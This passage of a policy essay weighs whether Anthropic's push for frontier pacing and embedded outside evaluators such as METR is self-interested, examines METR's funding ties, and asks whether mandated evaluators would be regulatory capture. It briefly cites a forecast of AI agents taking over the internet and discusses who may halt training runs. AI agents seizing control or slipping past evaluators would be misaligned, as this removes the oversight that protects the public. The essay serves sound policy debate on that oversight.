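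The charge of self-interest is more convincing when it concerns how companies describe their own mistakes. Alberto notes that the 2026 break-ins could be blamed on an uncontrollable technology or on "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The advice is sensible, but it also presents one company's failure as a problem shared by the whole industry. California's lawsuit treats the attack as the result of OpenAI's decisions about how to run its tests. Both explanations can be right, since a company can be careless with a technology that is also unusually hard to control.

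### Why motive does not settle the question

Amodei's financial interests can't show that he is wrong about AI, just as a seat belt maker's profit from a law requiring them can't show that seat belts don't save lives. Thompson (2026) allows in *Frontier Overhangs* that the companies may sincerely support pacing and also benefit from it strategically, because it would give them time to reduce the "overhangs" that rapid progress creates. An overhang is usually ability that has built up faster than people have put it to use. Amodei acknowledged a similar advantage when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

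A speaker's motive matters more when the public cannot check the claim. METR has checked Amodei's claim that research at Anthropic has accelerated, although it could not publish most of its best evidence, and outside reviewers examined the Hugging Face attack. Readers can judge those claims largely without considering what he stands to gain. But he gave no calculation in the essay's opening argument for his forecast about a group of agents taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months, so readers have good reason to discount it because of his position, even though he knows about unreleased models.

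The critics have interests too. Le Pogam runs an AI start-up, and Sacks is a technology investor. People can also support pacing for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's profits or to extinction. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, wants AI to advance quickly and argues that a smoother, slower process will get there sooner.

Motives also help predict what a company will do later. If Anthropic supports a waiting period only because it is ahead, it may withdraw that support after falling behind. That is a reason to require the waiting period by law, which the company cannot rewrite.

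### METR's money and personal ties

Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, and critics quickly questioned its independence. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR's *Why donate?* states that the group also cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. In a forum post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described a looser rule that allowed gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding (elizabethbarnes, in *elizabethbarnes s quick takes*). METR may have tightened its policy between the two statements, but it should say which rule applied to its past donations.

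METR also acknowledges that developers give it free use of their models. It therefore depends on them even without payment, because a developer it offended could stop cooperating.

The most widely shared accusation concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. The writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these organisations support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without verifying it. It cites a Forbes estimate that the stake Moskovitz gave away was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's valuation in May. Moskovitz replied that his shares are entirely in his foundation and do not benefit him personally. The head of Coefficient Giving said that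 the shares had not gone to his organisation.

Anthropic also has a family tie to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which The American Conservative states has partly funded METR. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) lists groups linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk, among METR's supporters, along with others such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. It also reports that several METR staff members used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

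METR can therefore truthfully deny that Anthropic pays it, but that doesn't answer the whole criticism. A rule against gifts from employees would not by itself exclude a foundation whose wealth depends partly on Anthropic's share price. METR promises that when it publishes an assessment, it will disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. The most useful disclosure here would be a list of donors who hold shares in the company being assessed. Nothing public shows that a donor has influenced METR's findings. METR has also criticised Anthropic's evidence more than once, which is hard to explain if it exists to flatter the company.

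The American Conservative is less accurate when it says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion. The Straits Times reports that each company expects to invest at least that much. Even so, Accenture's independence is more doubtful than METR's, because Anthropic directly funds Accenture's evaluation work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to have no financial dependence on it.

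### Would mandatory evaluators be regulatory capture?

A policy counts as regulatory capture only if industry influence caused it and it harms the public interest. Congress has not required embedded evaluators, so neither condition has been met. If Congress passed such a requirement in the form Amodei wants, people could easily suspect Anthropic's influence, given the $40 million it has put into advocacy for AI rules. But it would be hard to prove that the company caused the law, because others have wanted something similar for their own reasons. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September calling for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent".

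The second condition depends on the details.

| | At Anthropic now | In Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic pays for Accenture's work; METR uses its own funds | Anthropic favours pooled or government money in the long term |
| Who qualifies | Anthropic chooses | Independent outsiders, as in bank supervision |
| Who is exempt | Other companies have no duty | Companies below the frontier |
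| Who may stop a training run | Anthropic | A government regulator |

If each company pays an evaluator of its choice, evaluators will compete for contracts and the strict ones may lose. The researchers' letter rules out payments that depend on what an evaluator finds, but an evaluator that hopes to have its contract renewed can still feel pressure to be lenient. A levy on all frontier developers, paid into a fund that the government distributes, would remove most of that pressure.

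Strict qualifications could create the opposite problem, because few groups have the skills. The ChinaTalk discussion covered METR's "monopoly on trust". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. If a licence depended on past work inside frontier companies, those companies would decide who could qualify.

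The exemption for smaller companies makes regulatory capture less likely, because the companies that asked for the law bear the cost of complying with it. But a threshold can still be set to favor a particular company. A law that covered open models just behind the frontier and accepted Anthropic's existing arrangements as sufficient would burden its competitors while adding almost nothing to Anthropic's own compliance costs.

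The power to stop a training run matters most to the public, but outside evaluators currently can't stop Anthropic from training a model they consider dangerous. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's six staff members have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to them. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need its approval to publish anything.

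The small number of researchers is a further limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He still preferred having six people to having none.

In Amodei's plan, the evaluators would inform a regulator, which could block the run under a defined procedure. This seems better than giving the power to a private nonprofit that voters cannot remove. Le Pogam objects that Amodei has thought hard about controlling AI but has given no thought to controlling the officials who could switch it off. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, meet deadlines and allow appeals would answer part of this objection, as it does when a medicines regulator refuses a drug.

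A law like this, with pooled funding and a regulator able to act on evaluators' findings, would be hard to call capture even if Anthropic had written the first draft, because it would let outsiders stop the company's most valuable work. A law would probably meet the second condition if it let developers choose and pay their own evaluators, gave nobody the power to act on a bad report, and accepted the evaluators' presence as proof of safety. The companies could describe either law as mandatory embedded evaluation.
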